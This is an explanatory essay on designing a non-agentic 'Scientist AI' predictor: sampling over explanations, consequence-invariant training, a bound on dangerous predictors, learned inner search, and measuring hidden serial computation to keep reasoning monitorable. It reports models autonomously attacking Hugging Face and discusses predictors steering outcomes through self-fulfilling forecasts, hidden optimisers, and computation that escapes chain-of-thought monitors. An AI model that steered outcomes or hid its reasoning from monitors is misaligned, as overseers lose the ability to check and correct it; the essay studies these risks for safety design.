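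Suppose there are two explanations, A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and the software always proposes the one it doesn't currently hold. It always accepts a move from B to A, because A is more probable. It accepts a move from A to B with probability 0.3/0.7, or 3/7. If it starts from B, its chance of holding A after each step is 1.00, 0.57, 0.76, 0.68 and so on, approaching 0.70. At 0.70 the chance stops changing, because each step moves 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3 of the probability from A to B and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 from B to A.

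The chain reads its own random samples at every step, but uses them only as its current position. Being at B doesn't make B more probable, because the scores depend only on the question. In the two-author example, by contrast, sampling the schemer's phrase raised the probability the model gave to the schemer.

This protection takes many steps to work. If the software proposes a switch in only 1% of steps, it takes about 160 steps to shrink the influence of the starting explanation tenfold. A chain that starts from B and stops after 10 steps holds A with a probability of 0.09. Averaging a thousand such chains gives a precise estimate of the same wrong answer. Starting some chains from A would reveal the problem, because 96% of those would still hold A after 10 steps. Most of these serial steps add no reasoning, because the chain stays on the same explanation.

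A chain's mixing time is the number of steps it needs before its state barely depends on where it started. It can be very long when an explanation has several parts that only make sense together. Suppose a window is broken and a ring is missing. Either a burglar broke the window and took the ring, or the owner broke the window and hid the ring to claim the insurance. If the software changes one part at a time, it can only get from one explanation to the other through an unlikely mixture, such as one in which the owner broke the window and a burglar happened to take the ring. If that mixture is 10,000 times less probable than the current explanation, the chain accepts the move about once in 10,000 tries.

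### What happens without a correction step

Dropping the accept-or-reject step and letting a model keep revising its explanation is dangerous, though it might seem simpler. Iterated learning, which researchers use to study how languages change, illustrates the danger. Each learner in a chain forms a belief from what the previous learner produced, then produces something for the next.

Suppose explanation A has a prior probability of 0.2 and B has 0.8, but the evidence strongly favours A, so the first learner adopts A with probability 0.95. That learner writes a note that names the explanation it adopted 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. The second learner sees only the note. It updates the prior correctly, adopts an explanation with the resulting probability, and writes a note of its own. The chance that each successive learner adopts A is then

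0.95, 0.60, 0.41, 0.31, 0.26, ... → 0.20

The chain ends up at the prior, and the evidence no longer has any influence. Every learner reasoned perfectly from what it had, so better learners wouldn't help. The chain lacks a step that checks each explanation against the original evidence, as Metropolis–Hastings does when it scores a proposal. A predictor that summarises its reasoning and then continues from the summary alone would drift in the same way.

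### Running the chain on a language model

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, applied Metropolis–Hastings to the text of a language model that had not been trained with reinforcement learning. Their software writes a block of 192 tokens, then takes ten steps to improve the text so far. In each step, it picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version. After the ten steps, it adds the next block.

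The chain's target distribution is the model's probabilities for complete texts, raised to the power of 4 and rescaled, which favours texts that were already likely. Sharpening each token's probabilities separately gives a different result. Suppose one opening word has a single continuation, with a total probability of 0.4, and another has three continuations with 0.2 each. Squaring the probabilities of the opening words favours the second word, by 0.36 to 0.16, but squaring the probabilities of the complete texts favours the first, by 0.16 to a total of 0.12. To sharpen the distribution over complete texts, the software has to take into account the possible continuations of each word.

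The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond). The last row gives results for the same model after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

| Method | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Sharpening each token | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
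| Metropolis–Hastings on whole texts | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

The chain nearly matched reinforcement learning in mathematics and science and beat it in programming, without any training. But sharpening each token, which needs no chain, accounts for 19 of the 25 points gained in mathematics. Two steps per block added 3 to 4 points over none, increasing from two to ten added at most another 3 to 4, and further steps made little difference. The method generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

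Ten steps are probably too few for a chain over long texts to become independent of its starting text, and later work suggests the same. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that such chains mix slowly, and attributes the better answers to the algorithm's tendency to move towards more probable texts. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) attribute the slow mixing to the choice of where to rewrite. Most tokens are nearly certain, and the real alternatives lie at a few clustered decision points, so picking a position at random usually wastes the step. Their method concentrates on those points and tries several alternatives at each.

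The improvement is also less reliable on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested the method on AIME problems with Qwen3-4B-Base. The chain solved 13.8% of the 2025 problems, and always taking the most likely token solved 13.3%. On 90 earlier problems, the chain solved 10.0% and taking the most likely token solved 11.1%. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% under standard sampling to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 7% to 13%.

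Other researchers have replaced the chain. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) drops it because its mixing time can grow exponentially. *Power-SMC* (2026) generates many texts in parallel, gives each a weight, and occasionally copies the high-weight texts and discards the low-weight ones. It was 7 to 40 times faster than the chain and did as well or better in 13 of 16 comparisons. However, *A Critical Look* found that within 64 tokens, a handful of texts in a set of 64 held nearly all the weight, so the set carried only as much information as about 8 texts.

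For a predictor, the larger problem is that the chain's target distribution is sharpened. This has the same drawback as DiffusionGemma's sharpening, since an explanation with a 30% chance of being true would come up only about 3% of the time if it had a single rival. These experiments show that a chain can find better reasoning, but none of them tests whether it can sample explanations in proportion to their posterior probabilities, as the averaging formula requires.

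### Doing the search during training

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues decided against using MCMC as the main method for the Scientist AI. They called it slow and often inaccurate, mainly because chains get stuck near one group of good explanations. A chain also has to restart its search for every question. They prefer amortised inference, which trains a network to produce good explanations directly. Training takes a lot of computation, but the network then needs little to answer each question. It can also learn patterns from explanations it has seen and use them to predict where others might be, while a plain chain has to find them by taking random steps.

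An earlier method used the chain during training. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) adjusts a model to give correct answers a high probability on average over all the reasoning it might write. For each training question, the software stores one piece of reasoning that leads to the right answer, and the model proposes new ones. Because a proposal doesn't depend on the stored reasoning and is judged only by whether its answer is right, the Metropolis–Hastings rule simplifies to replacing the stored reasoning whenever the new one also reaches the right answer. Hu and colleagues expect this kind of method to do poorly when good reasoning is hard to find by chance.

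Their own method uses a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which is trained to produce each explanation with a probability proportional to its score. If explanations A and B have scores of 0.7 and 0.3, a GFlowNet should produce A 70% of the time and B 30%. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the score, so it would learn to produce A every time.

The training compares an explanation, z, with a longer one, z′, that continues it. With R for the score, the loss for the pair is

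(log [q(continue to z′ and stop) / q(stop at z)] − log [R(z′) / R(z)])²

If the longer explanation scores twice as high, the network should be twice as likely to continue to it as to stop. The unknown total cancels here too. When the loss is zero for every pair, the network samples explanations exactly in proportion to their scores.

Hu and colleagues first tested this on a task with a known answer. They prompted GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, for random whole numbers from 0 to 100, and the numbers it produced were far from evenly distributed. Reinforcement learning with a reward for valid numbers hardly helped, because every valid number earned the same reward however unevenly the model sampled them. After GFlowNet training, the distribution was almost perfectly even. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match, fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

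They then trained GPT-J to add and subtract with a calculator that could handle only two numbers at a time, so the model had to plan the intermediate steps. It learned from 50 worked examples and 1,000 problems with answers, each with three or four numbers. The table shows the percentage of new problems it solved.

| Training method | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
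| Imitating worked examples | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning did badly partly because the model that scored the reasoning couldn't distinguish good reasoning from bad. The trained network produced texts that scored highly but used the calculator incorrectly. Sampling in proportion to the score is less vulnerable to such scoring errors because it spreads probability across texts instead of concentrating it on the highest-scoring one, but it still favors texts whose scores are too high. Hu and colleagues say that their method improves how a model uses its knowledge, not the knowledge itself, so it doesn't repair poor calibration.

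In another test, GPT-J classified sentences from film reviews as fact or opinion. For each sentence, the model sampled ten reasons, gave an answer for each reason and took a majority vote. With 10 labelled examples, GFlowNet training reached 71.4% accuracy and imitation reached 64.3%. With 50, imitation was slightly ahead. A predictor should average the probabilities instead, since a majority vote would turn a 62% chance of rain into "yes".

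These experiments are small and old by current standards. The sampler also writes each explanation one token at a time, conditioning on the tokens it has already sampled. If it has learned to sample explanations in the right proportions, the only effect is that each run follows a single path, and averaging over runs removes that effect. Taking more samples won't correct wrong proportions.

A designer could fix wrong proportions by using the trained sampler to propose moves for a Metropolis–Hastings chain. Suppose the sampler produces explanation A 90% of the time and explanation B 10%, when the right shares are 70% and 30%. The chain corrects this by always accepting a proposed move from A to B but accepting a move from B to A only about 26% of the time. Its starting bias then shrinks tenfold in about six steps, compared with 160 for the slow chain. This works only if the sampler sometimes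 proposes every explanation that matters and the scores are right.

### How the Explainer works

In the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, the Explainer proposes a small set of statements for each question and can also propose an order for the predictor to judge them in. If the question mentions that somebody made a claim, the Explainer must include the claim itself among the statements.

Suppose the context is "an inspector wrote that the main beam is sound", and the question is whether a bridge will hold a heavy truck. The Explainer has to propose "the main beam is sound", and it might add "the inspector examined the beam". The predictor gives "the inspector examined the beam" a probability of 0.9. It gives "the main beam is sound" a probability of 0.95 if the inspector examined the beam and 0.6 if not. It gives the bridge a probability of 0.99 of holding if the beam is sound and 0.4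 if it isn't.

In each run, the software draws "true" or "false" for the examination, then for the beam, and then records the predictor's answer. One run might draw "true" and then "false" and return 0.4. Over many runs, the average approaches 0.94. Each run makes three judgements in sequence, which takes 120 layers in a 40-layer network. A person can read the statements that connect the judgements. The runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel.

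This procedure conditions on sampled outputs, because a sampled "true" enters the input for the next judgement. Unlike in chain of thought, however, the predictor judges each statement before anything relies on it, so writing "the beam is sound" doesn't make it count as true. The software also draws "false" with the probability the predictor assigns to it, whereas a model that writes its reasoning as ordinary text has no rule that makes it consider the opposite of each sentence.

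Averaging therefore keeps the system from committing to one path, and judging each statement keeps it from treating z as true just because it said z. Neither corrects consistent errors. In the example of a message passed from person to person, suppose the predictor puts the chance of a reversal at 0.08 instead of 0.1. After five people, it will answer 0.71 instead of 0.66, however many runs it averages.

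The choice of statements also matters, because an imperfect predictor may give a different final answer for each set. If its probabilities were perfectly coherent, every set would give the same answer, since the averaging formula holds for all of them, and an Explainer could propose irrelevant or slanted statements without affecting the result. Fornasiere and colleagues defend the design by comparing it to proof systems, in which a checker can benefit from advice without trusting it. But a proof checker can reject a bad proof, whereas irrelevant or slanted statements may change an imperfect predictor's answer.

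An Explainer that could choose among many sets of statements might be able to move the answer by several percentage points, or more on some questions, judging by the gaps Potash found between direct and combined answers. This influence becomes dangerous if the Explainer's training favours particular outcomes. Bengio and colleagues reply that misleading arguments create inconsistencies among the predictor's probabilities, and that training penalises these. This reduces the problem as the predictor improves. In the meantime, a tester could run several independently trained Explainers on the same question and check whether the answers agree.

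### When a rare explanation goes missing

Even a perfect sampler can miss something important if it draws too few samples. Suppose a guardrail has to judge whether it is safe to mix the contents of two bottles. There is a 1% chance that one bottle is mislabeled. If it is, the mixture will injure someone with probability 0.9, and otherwise it is harmless. The probability of injury is therefore 0.9%, and the guardrail should block anything above 0.5%.

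If the predictor draws 20 samples, the chance that none of them includes the wrong label is 0.99^20, or about 82%. When that happens, it reports no risk and the guardrail allows the mixture. In most of the other cases, one sample includes the wrong label and the predictor reports 4.5%, five times the true risk. The average over many queries is exactly right, but most individual answers are dangerously wrong. The predictor would need about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of including the wrong label at least once.

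Raising the possibility of a wrong label can even make the answer worse. If the Explainer never mentions the label, the predictor's direct estimate might still reflect that labels are sometimes wrong. But if the set includes the statement that the label is wrong, and all 20 samples draw "false" for it, the predictor conditions every answer on the label being correct.

If the Explainer does propose the statement, the software can work out both cases and weight them using the probability of 0.01 that the predictor has already given it. This gives 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.009, with no sampling error. The software can't do this for every combination of twenty statements, but it can for the few that make harm much more likely. Alternatively, it can draw the wrong label half the time, then multiply the answers from those samples by 0.01/0.5 and the others by 0.99/0.5. The average is still correct,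 and the chance that 20 samples all miss the wrong label falls to about one in a million.

A possibility that the Explainer never proposes is harder to deal with, because the result then depends on the predictor's direct estimate. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues compared the search for good theories to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. Someone can use the mountains already found to guess where others are, but can't be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot. They suggested giving the system every theory that human scientists have proposed, so that it at least doesn't overlook those.

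They also suggested training the system to look for short explanations that reduce uncertainty about the answer. This could give rare dangers too little attention. Even knowing for certain whether the mixture will injure someone would remove only about 0.07 bits of uncertainty, compared with one bit for a question with even odds. Training would therefore do little to teach the Explainer to mention the label. A designer could instead require it to include a fixed list of known hazards, as it already must include every claim that somebody makes in the question.

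## Training the predictor without rewarding it for outcomes

Suppose a hospital trains a looped network to estimate the chance that a patient will be readmitted. The network returns a single probability, draws no random samples and never reads text it has written. But the hospital rewards it whenever costs fall in the weeks after an answer. Low estimates lead doctors to send patients home sooner, which saves money, so training pushes the estimates down. The estimates now serve the goal of cutting costs, even though the network had no sampled feedback.

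Bengio and colleagues rule out this kind of training by requiring "consequence invariance", which means that no part of training may depend on the effects of using the predictor's answers.

### What training may not reward

The rule also covers cases that look harmless. Suppose a team that cares only about accuracy saves ten versions of a forecaster, publishes forecasts from each for a month, and keeps the version whose forecasts came true most often. A forecast of a fuel shortage can cause panic buying and so come true, so this method favors versions that tend to make self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio and colleagues therefore allow a team to choose between versions only by their performance on the fixed dataset. The team can add what happened after a published forecast to the data for a later training run, as an ordinary record, but not to the data for the current one. Fornasiere and colleagues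 also exclude training for *anticipated* future performance, so simulating the month wouldn't get around the rule.

The predictor still has to learn about consequences, because a guardrail has to predict them. Training may penalise it for giving the wrong probability that a drug will cause harm, but not for causing harm.

The 2026 paper also states the rule mathematically, using swaps of possible futures that leave the past and the prior unchanged, such as exchanging heads and tails in all future coin tosses. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such swap, it treats a predictor and its swapped counterpart in exactly corresponding ways. Training that favoured predictors for bringing about heads would fail because it would treat the two differently.

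In the paper's main example, a marker moves one step left or right along a line each turn. If the predictor gives a probability between 0.25 and 0.75 for a step to the right, that becomes the true probability, so a predictor could steer the marker without ever being wrong. But left and right are mirror images, so a consequence-invariant predictor that gives 0.7 at position −3 must give 0.3 at position 3. It can push the marker towards 0, which is its own mirror image, but it can't push it towards position 5 from everywhere, because that would take a forecast above 0.5 at both −3 and 3. The condition therefore prevents steering only where the world has a suitable symmetry.

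Bengio and colleagues apply the condition to the training process because a half-trained network will make lopsided errors by accident. They leave open exactly how the mathematical condition relates to the plain rule. One construction they suggest for meeting the plain rule splits the loss in two:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; D_n) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past))

The first part scores the predictor's beliefs about the past and about how causes work. The second scores its predictions of the future, with those beliefs held fixed. The sg stands for "stop-gradient", an operation that blocks the second part's gradient from passing back through the beliefs. But if one network produces both the beliefs and the predictions, the second part still changes weights that the beliefs depend on, so the separation would be incomplete.

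### A bound on dangerous predictors

Even training that follows the rule could produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that neither a network with random weights nor the ideal scientist it is trained towards has coherent goals. The risk lies between these two points, and no real training run reaches the ideal.

To bound this risk, Bengio and colleagues first choose a harmful event, H, such as the system escaping human oversight. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. They then sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by loss, so that predictors in the same band are about equally far from the posterior.

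R_shell describes networks before training. It is the fraction of predictors in a band that are dangerous, taken from whichever band has the highest fraction. C_bad describes what training does. It is a limit on how many times more common dangerous predictors can become within any band. The theorem is

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The bound holds because the dangerous fraction in every band starts at R_shell or less and grows by at most a factor of C_bad, and the average over bands can't exceed the highest fraction in any band.

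Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are three bands, in which one untrained network in 5 million, one in a million and one in 2 million is dangerous. R_shell is then one in a million. If training makes dangerous networks at most 50 times as common within a band (C_bad = 50), the chance of ending up with one is at most 1 in 20,000. If C_bad were a million, the bound would be 1 and would be useless.

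The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, so it is reassuring only if separate arguments show that C_bad and R_shell are both small. The argument for C_bad is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal favouring the dangerous predictors. R_shell should be small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors, which random weights are very unlikely to produce. The theorem also doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes, and it measures danger using the posterior's predictions, which could be wrong.

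Bengio and colleagues admit that nobody can compute either number directly. They suggest training many networks and searching narrow bands for dangerous networks. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it. The bands that matter most are the hardest to study, because a network with random weights almost never predicts as well as a trained one.

In the theorem, a predictor is a function that gives a probability for each query. The theorem applies equally whether a network computes that function with 40 separate layers, with four layers looped ten times, or by averaging over sampled explanations, so it neither favours nor excludes loops. But the architecture affects both numbers, because it influences which functions random weights tend to produce and which ones training can reach. A looped network reuses its weights, so a single fault could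 cause related errors on many questions, which might raise R_shell. It also has fewer weights in which to store a goal, which might lower R_shell. There seem to be no measurements that would settle this.

### Signals for training the extra steps

The simplest way to train the steps between the question and the answer is to score only the final probability, q, against a fixed record of what is true. The usual log loss is −log q if the statement is true and −log(1 − q) if it is false. If 62% of statements like this one are true, the average loss is lowest at q = 0.62. This training signal is consequence-invariant because it doesn't depend on what people do with the answer. However, it doesn't restrict the latent state in the intermediate steps, so the network can use that state for anything that improves the answer.

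Training can also score the answer after every loop, as Ouro's does, and remain just as consequence-invariant. Each loop scores best by giving the most accurate probability it can compute by that point, so an early loop that can't yet distinguish two cases should give a probability that reflects that uncertainty. However, this scoring may favour states that already resemble answers over states that would be useful only to later loops.

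A third approach trains a sampler to match a posterior over explanations, as Hu and colleagues do with GFlowNets. The network learns from its own samples, but these are drawn during training, and the target stays fixed. The method is consequence-invariant if each explanation's score comes only from the prior and the data. If the score came from users' approval, the same algorithm would learn to produce explanations that please people.

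Reinforcement learning is the most contentious option. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (Williams and Tureci, 2026) reports that earlier attempts to improve Ouro with it had achieved little. In the standard method, GRPO, the model writes several responses to each question. Those whose final answer matches the key get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one response in four is right, its advantage is about +1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

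In a looped model, GRPO adjusts only the token probabilities that come out of the last loop. Williams and Tureci blame this for the earlier failures. Their method, RLTT, reads off the probabilities after all four of Ouro's loops and applies the reward to a weighted sum:

advantage × (w₁ log P₁ + w₂ log P₂ + w₃ log P₃ + w₄ log P₄)

P₁ is the probability of the written token after the first loop, P₂ is its probability after the second, and so on. The weights add up to 1 and come from Ouro's estimate of when to stop looping. The table shows the percentage of problems that the larger Ouro model solved. Both kinds of reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems.

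| Test | Before | With GRPO | With RLTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.6 | 79.0 | 86.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| AIME 2026 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 18.7 | 19.7 | 38.4 |

An AIME set has only 30 problems, so the gain over GRPO on the 2024 set comes from five of them. The tests cut responses off at about 3,000 tokens or fewer, and the model trained with RLTT reached its answers in fewer tokens, so some of the improvement probably comes from finishing before the cutoff.

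RLTT's reward is consequence-invariant because the answer key is fixed, but it gives a predictor the wrong target. If the right answer is "yes" 62% of the time, a model that always answers "yes" gets an average reward of 0.62, while one that answers "yes" 62% of the time gets only 0.53. The model therefore maximizes its reward by always giving the likelier answer with certainty, however weak the evidence. Williams and Tureci found that RLTT made the model's token predictions more certain than GRPO did. They regard this as justified confidence, and they report that repeated samples stayed diverse. That would be good enough for a mathematics solver, but a predictor needs to give "yes" a probability of 0.62.

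A designer could correct the training target by having the model state a probability and rewarding it according to the log loss, but the reward would still train the model to choose its sampled steps for their results. A looped network that makes no random choices doesn't need a reward, because ordinary training can backpropagate the error in its answer through the loops.

Williams and Tureci also describe LSRL, a method for Huginn that turns each intermediate latent state into text and has another model, GPT-4.1 nano, grade it. This raised Huginn's scores by 4.27 points on GSM8K and 2.06 on MathQA. LSRL rewards latent states for producing text that the grader scores highly, even if the text is incorrect.

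| Training signal | Independent of effects in the world? | Is the posterior the best answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss on the final answer | Yes, with fixed data | Yes |
| Log loss after every loop | Yes, with fixed data | Yes |
| Matching a posterior over explanations | Yes, if scores use only the prior and the data | Yes |
| Reward for matching an answer key (RLTT) | Yes | No, certainty scores higher |
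| A model's grades for latent steps (LSRL) | Yes, if the grader stays fixed | No, the grader's preferences decide |
| Reward for what happens after deployment | No | No |

A reward can be unsafe even when anyone can check the predictor's answer. Anyone can check next month whether there was a fuel shortage, but the predictor's answer can cause the shortage, whereas it can't change the correct solution to a mathematics problem.

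### Search that nobody designed

Fixed data and a good loss don't determine how the network gets its answers. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training might produce a network that runs a search, generating options and keeping those that score best by some internal standard. On varied, difficult tasks, such a network could do better than one that stores a response for each situation. Training selects only for performance, so the network's internal standard might match the training objective on the training data and differ from it elsewhere. Extra serial steps make such a search more plausible, because searching takes many steps and requires storing partial results.

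Researchers have found learned search in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can't undo a bad push. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues studied a recurrent network, which applies the same weights repeatedly while carrying a latent state forward, much like a looped transformer. They found a plan in that state that predicted the network's moves about 50 steps ahead and affected what it did. The plan grew longer and better over the first few steps of a level.

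The network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more serial steps to compute before it had to commit to a push. Taufeeque and colleagues showed that training encouraged this pacing. A predictor with a fixed number of loops can't adjust how long it computes, but one with a learned halting gate can.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues then worked out part of the mechanism. Some channels of the latent state act as maps of the level, one for each direction of movement. High activation at a square means that if a box reaches it, the network will push the box in that channel's direction. Learned filters extend the planned paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Negative values mark obstacles. Bush and colleagues (2025) reported similar evidence of planning in a Sokoban network and showed that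 editing the plan changed the network's behaviour.

The training was "model-free", so nobody had built in a planning procedure or a model of the game. But it was reinforcement learning that rewarded solving levels, so the plans were predictably aimed at solving levels. The studies show that repeated computation can turn into search without anyone designing it. They don't show that training on prediction alone would produce search, or that search produced that way would have aims of its own.

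A good predictor may well need to search. For example, it might estimate whether a Sokoban level has a solution by looking for one, and the goal of that search would come from the question. The dangerous kind of search looks through the predictor's *possible answers* for the one with the best effects. Finding search inside a network therefore doesn't by itself show that the network is an agent. A tester would also have to find out which options the search compares.

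Bengio and colleagues reply to Hubinger's argument by counting errors. They imagine a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail has to misjudge 100 critical turns with each of 100 users before severe harm results. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues stress that this is an illustration and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. But assuming independence makes the risk look far smaller than it might be. An inner search with a harmful aim would produce all 10,000 errors together, and so would a single blind spot for slow, cumulative harm. If one network in a million had such a flaw (another invented number), R_shell would be at least one in a million.

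They also argue that a hidden optimiser would have to either show up in the statements the predictor reasons through or maintain a consistent pattern of wrong probabilities, which raises the loss. But a predictor that loops over a latent state produces no statements between loops that could be contradicted.

### Does thinking require choosing?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's view of thinking poses a more basic problem for the design. Byrnes thinks that deciding to think a thought is like deciding to take an action, and that getting good at it takes reinforcement learning. A mathematician facing a differential equation, for example, might try differentiating both sides or check whether it can be treated as a linear algebra problem. There are far too many such ideas to try them all, so the mathematician has to learn from experience which ones are worth pursuing. If Byrnes is right,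 a predictor that deliberates well contains something that chooses thoughts for their results, which looks a lot like an agent.

Byrnes also doubts that avoiding goals would be practical. He argues in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that a general AI without preferences about the future wouldn't do anything notable, and would lose out to a less cautious company's system that had them. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes a similar case against AI that only supplies information, such as a map program, arguing that all problems are really reinforcement-learning problems.

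A predictor has less to achieve than the systems Byrnes has in mind, because it only has to answer questions rather than found companies. Byrnes also traces the tendency to seek power to preferences about the future state of the world, especially the distant future. Choosing a line of thought because it makes the current answer more accurate doesn't require such preferences. In Byrnes's picture of the brain, the cortex without the older regions that supply its drives could only build a model of the world by learning to predict, and so would learn how the world is but not how it ought to be. A predictor that learns only from prediction errors is in much the same position.

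But if training without rewards is less efficient, a designer will need a bigger network or a longer run to reach the same ability, and both give unwanted search more opportunity to develop. It is an open question whether the safer signal outweighs these drawbacks.

Fornasiere and colleagues answer the objection differently, by dividing the work between a generator, which chooses which ideas to pursue, and an estimator, which is the only part that has to be neutral. Bengio and colleagues go further and let the surrounding code consult an untrusted AI agent. On this reply, the estimator could have no goals even if Byrnes is right about thinking.

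The reply is most convincing when an answer is easier to check than to find. If the generator outputs a 40-move solution to a Sokoban level, the estimator can check it by following the moves. But there may be no short argument to check when the output is that the level has no solution, and the estimator has to consider possibilities that the generator left out. A guardrail's most important judgement, that an action won't cause harm, is usually of this second kind, and the estimator then needs some ability to explore by itself.

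The estimator could get that ability from loops, but the same weights would then decide which possibilities to explore and how probable each one is. The division of work would no longer protect the estimator's neutrality, which would depend entirely on the training signal. To keep the division, a designer could leave open-ended exploration to the generator and train the estimator's loops only with log loss on fixed data.

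## Measuring and reading the hidden computation

Training a predictor only on fixed data removes one reason for it to develop goals, but someone still has to check what it learned. Written reasoning makes this much easier. In July 2026, several OpenAI models autonomously attacked Hugging Face. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that Peter Wildeford, a policy director at a Washington think tank, considers reading the models' chains of thought one of the only ways to piece together what had happened. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) notes that monitoring written reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

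A predictor that loops over a latent state leaves no such record. Its designer needs to know how much computation goes unrecorded, and how much of it people can recover in other ways.

### Counting the hidden steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the unrecorded part of the computation by its opaque serial depth, the longest chain of serial steps between two points a person can read. In an ordinary language model, the readable points are the question and every token the model writes.

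The measure counts elementary operations instead of layers, because it isn't clear what a layer is in an unfamiliar design. Each operation adds, multiplies or compares two numbers, or applies a simple function to one. Operations that can run at the same time count as one step. Adding four numbers therefore takes two steps, because the network can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

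The algorithm starts at each readable point and traces back through everything that feeds into it, stopping when it reaches another readable point. The depth is the length of the longest path it finds. The paper's smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Operations, in order | Steps |
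|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply by a weight, apply ReLU | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply, add four numbers, apply ReLU | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| Output | Multiply, add four numbers | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Whole network | | 9 |

Strictly, the depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function, so 9 is only an upper bound. A network that follows 1,024 links one at a time looks very deep, but doubling the distance covered in each round would take only ten rounds. The size limit is needed because a table of every possible input and its answer would make almost any computation look shallow.

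Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out upper bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, at the longest text each model accepts:

| Model | Opaque serial depth, at most |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Longer texts also add little depth. The 27B model's depth is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T steps, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds 20 steps.

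Loops increase the depth much faster. Suppose the 27B model repeated a block that made up half of its depth, or 5,831 steps. No such model exists, but with four loops its depth would be 5,831 + 4 × 5,831, or about 29,000. With 32 loops, it would be about 192,000.

These numbers are upper limits on a network's hidden computation, and the actual amount may be much lower. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) tested how many dependent lines of a short program the smaller Ouro model could follow without writing anything. The model could follow 0 lines with one loop, 1.6 with two, 2.3 with three and 2.2 with four or five. The fourth and fifth loops added thousands of hidden steps but did not measurably improve its reasoning on this task.

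### What counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which points a tester treats as readable. The table applies the analysis by Brown-Cohen and colleagues to a 40-layer network, counting each layer as one step to keep the numbers simple. The row for looped transformers is an addition to their analysis and follows the same logic.

| Design | Longest hidden path |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought, 500 tokens | 40 |
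| Looped transformer, 4 loops of all 40 layers | 160 |
| Recurrent layers that pass a state along 500 tokens | 540 |
| Continuous thought (Coconut), 500 thoughts | 20,000 |
| Text diffusion, if every draft is readable | 40 |
| Unreadable memory that lasts between queries | No limit |

In a recurrent network, the state can pass through all 40 layers and along all 500 tokens, so the two numbers add. In Coconut they multiply, because each thought goes through the whole network and is then fed back in as a vector. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that nobody can read those vectors, but say this is uncertain. The last row gives another reason for the Scientist AI rule against memory between queries.

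The figure for text diffusion is the most debatable. It fits LLaDA, which keeps only text between rounds, but DiffusionGemma also passes on a weighted average of token vectors, which isn't text. If a tester therefore refused to count DiffusionGemma's drafts as readable, the hidden path would run through up to 48 rounds, or 1,920 layers in this example. Even readable drafts may not explain much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that they may be only snapshots of an unfinished answer, whereas a chain of thought often sets out an argument.

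Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a more exact rule. A point counts as readable only if the model first learned to produce ordinary human material there, such as text or code. The model must also output only tokens there whose meanings come from that training, and nobody may have altered it so that the tokens stand for another kind of data. Coconut's thoughts and mixtures of several tokens both fail this test.

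For a standard transformer, Redwood's version of the depth is roughly

layers × (4 × log₂ vector length + log₂ text length + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. For a looped block, Redwood multiplies the depth of one loop by the number of loops. No open model that reasons in written text exceeds 17,000 by this measure, and the figure has grown little in recent years.

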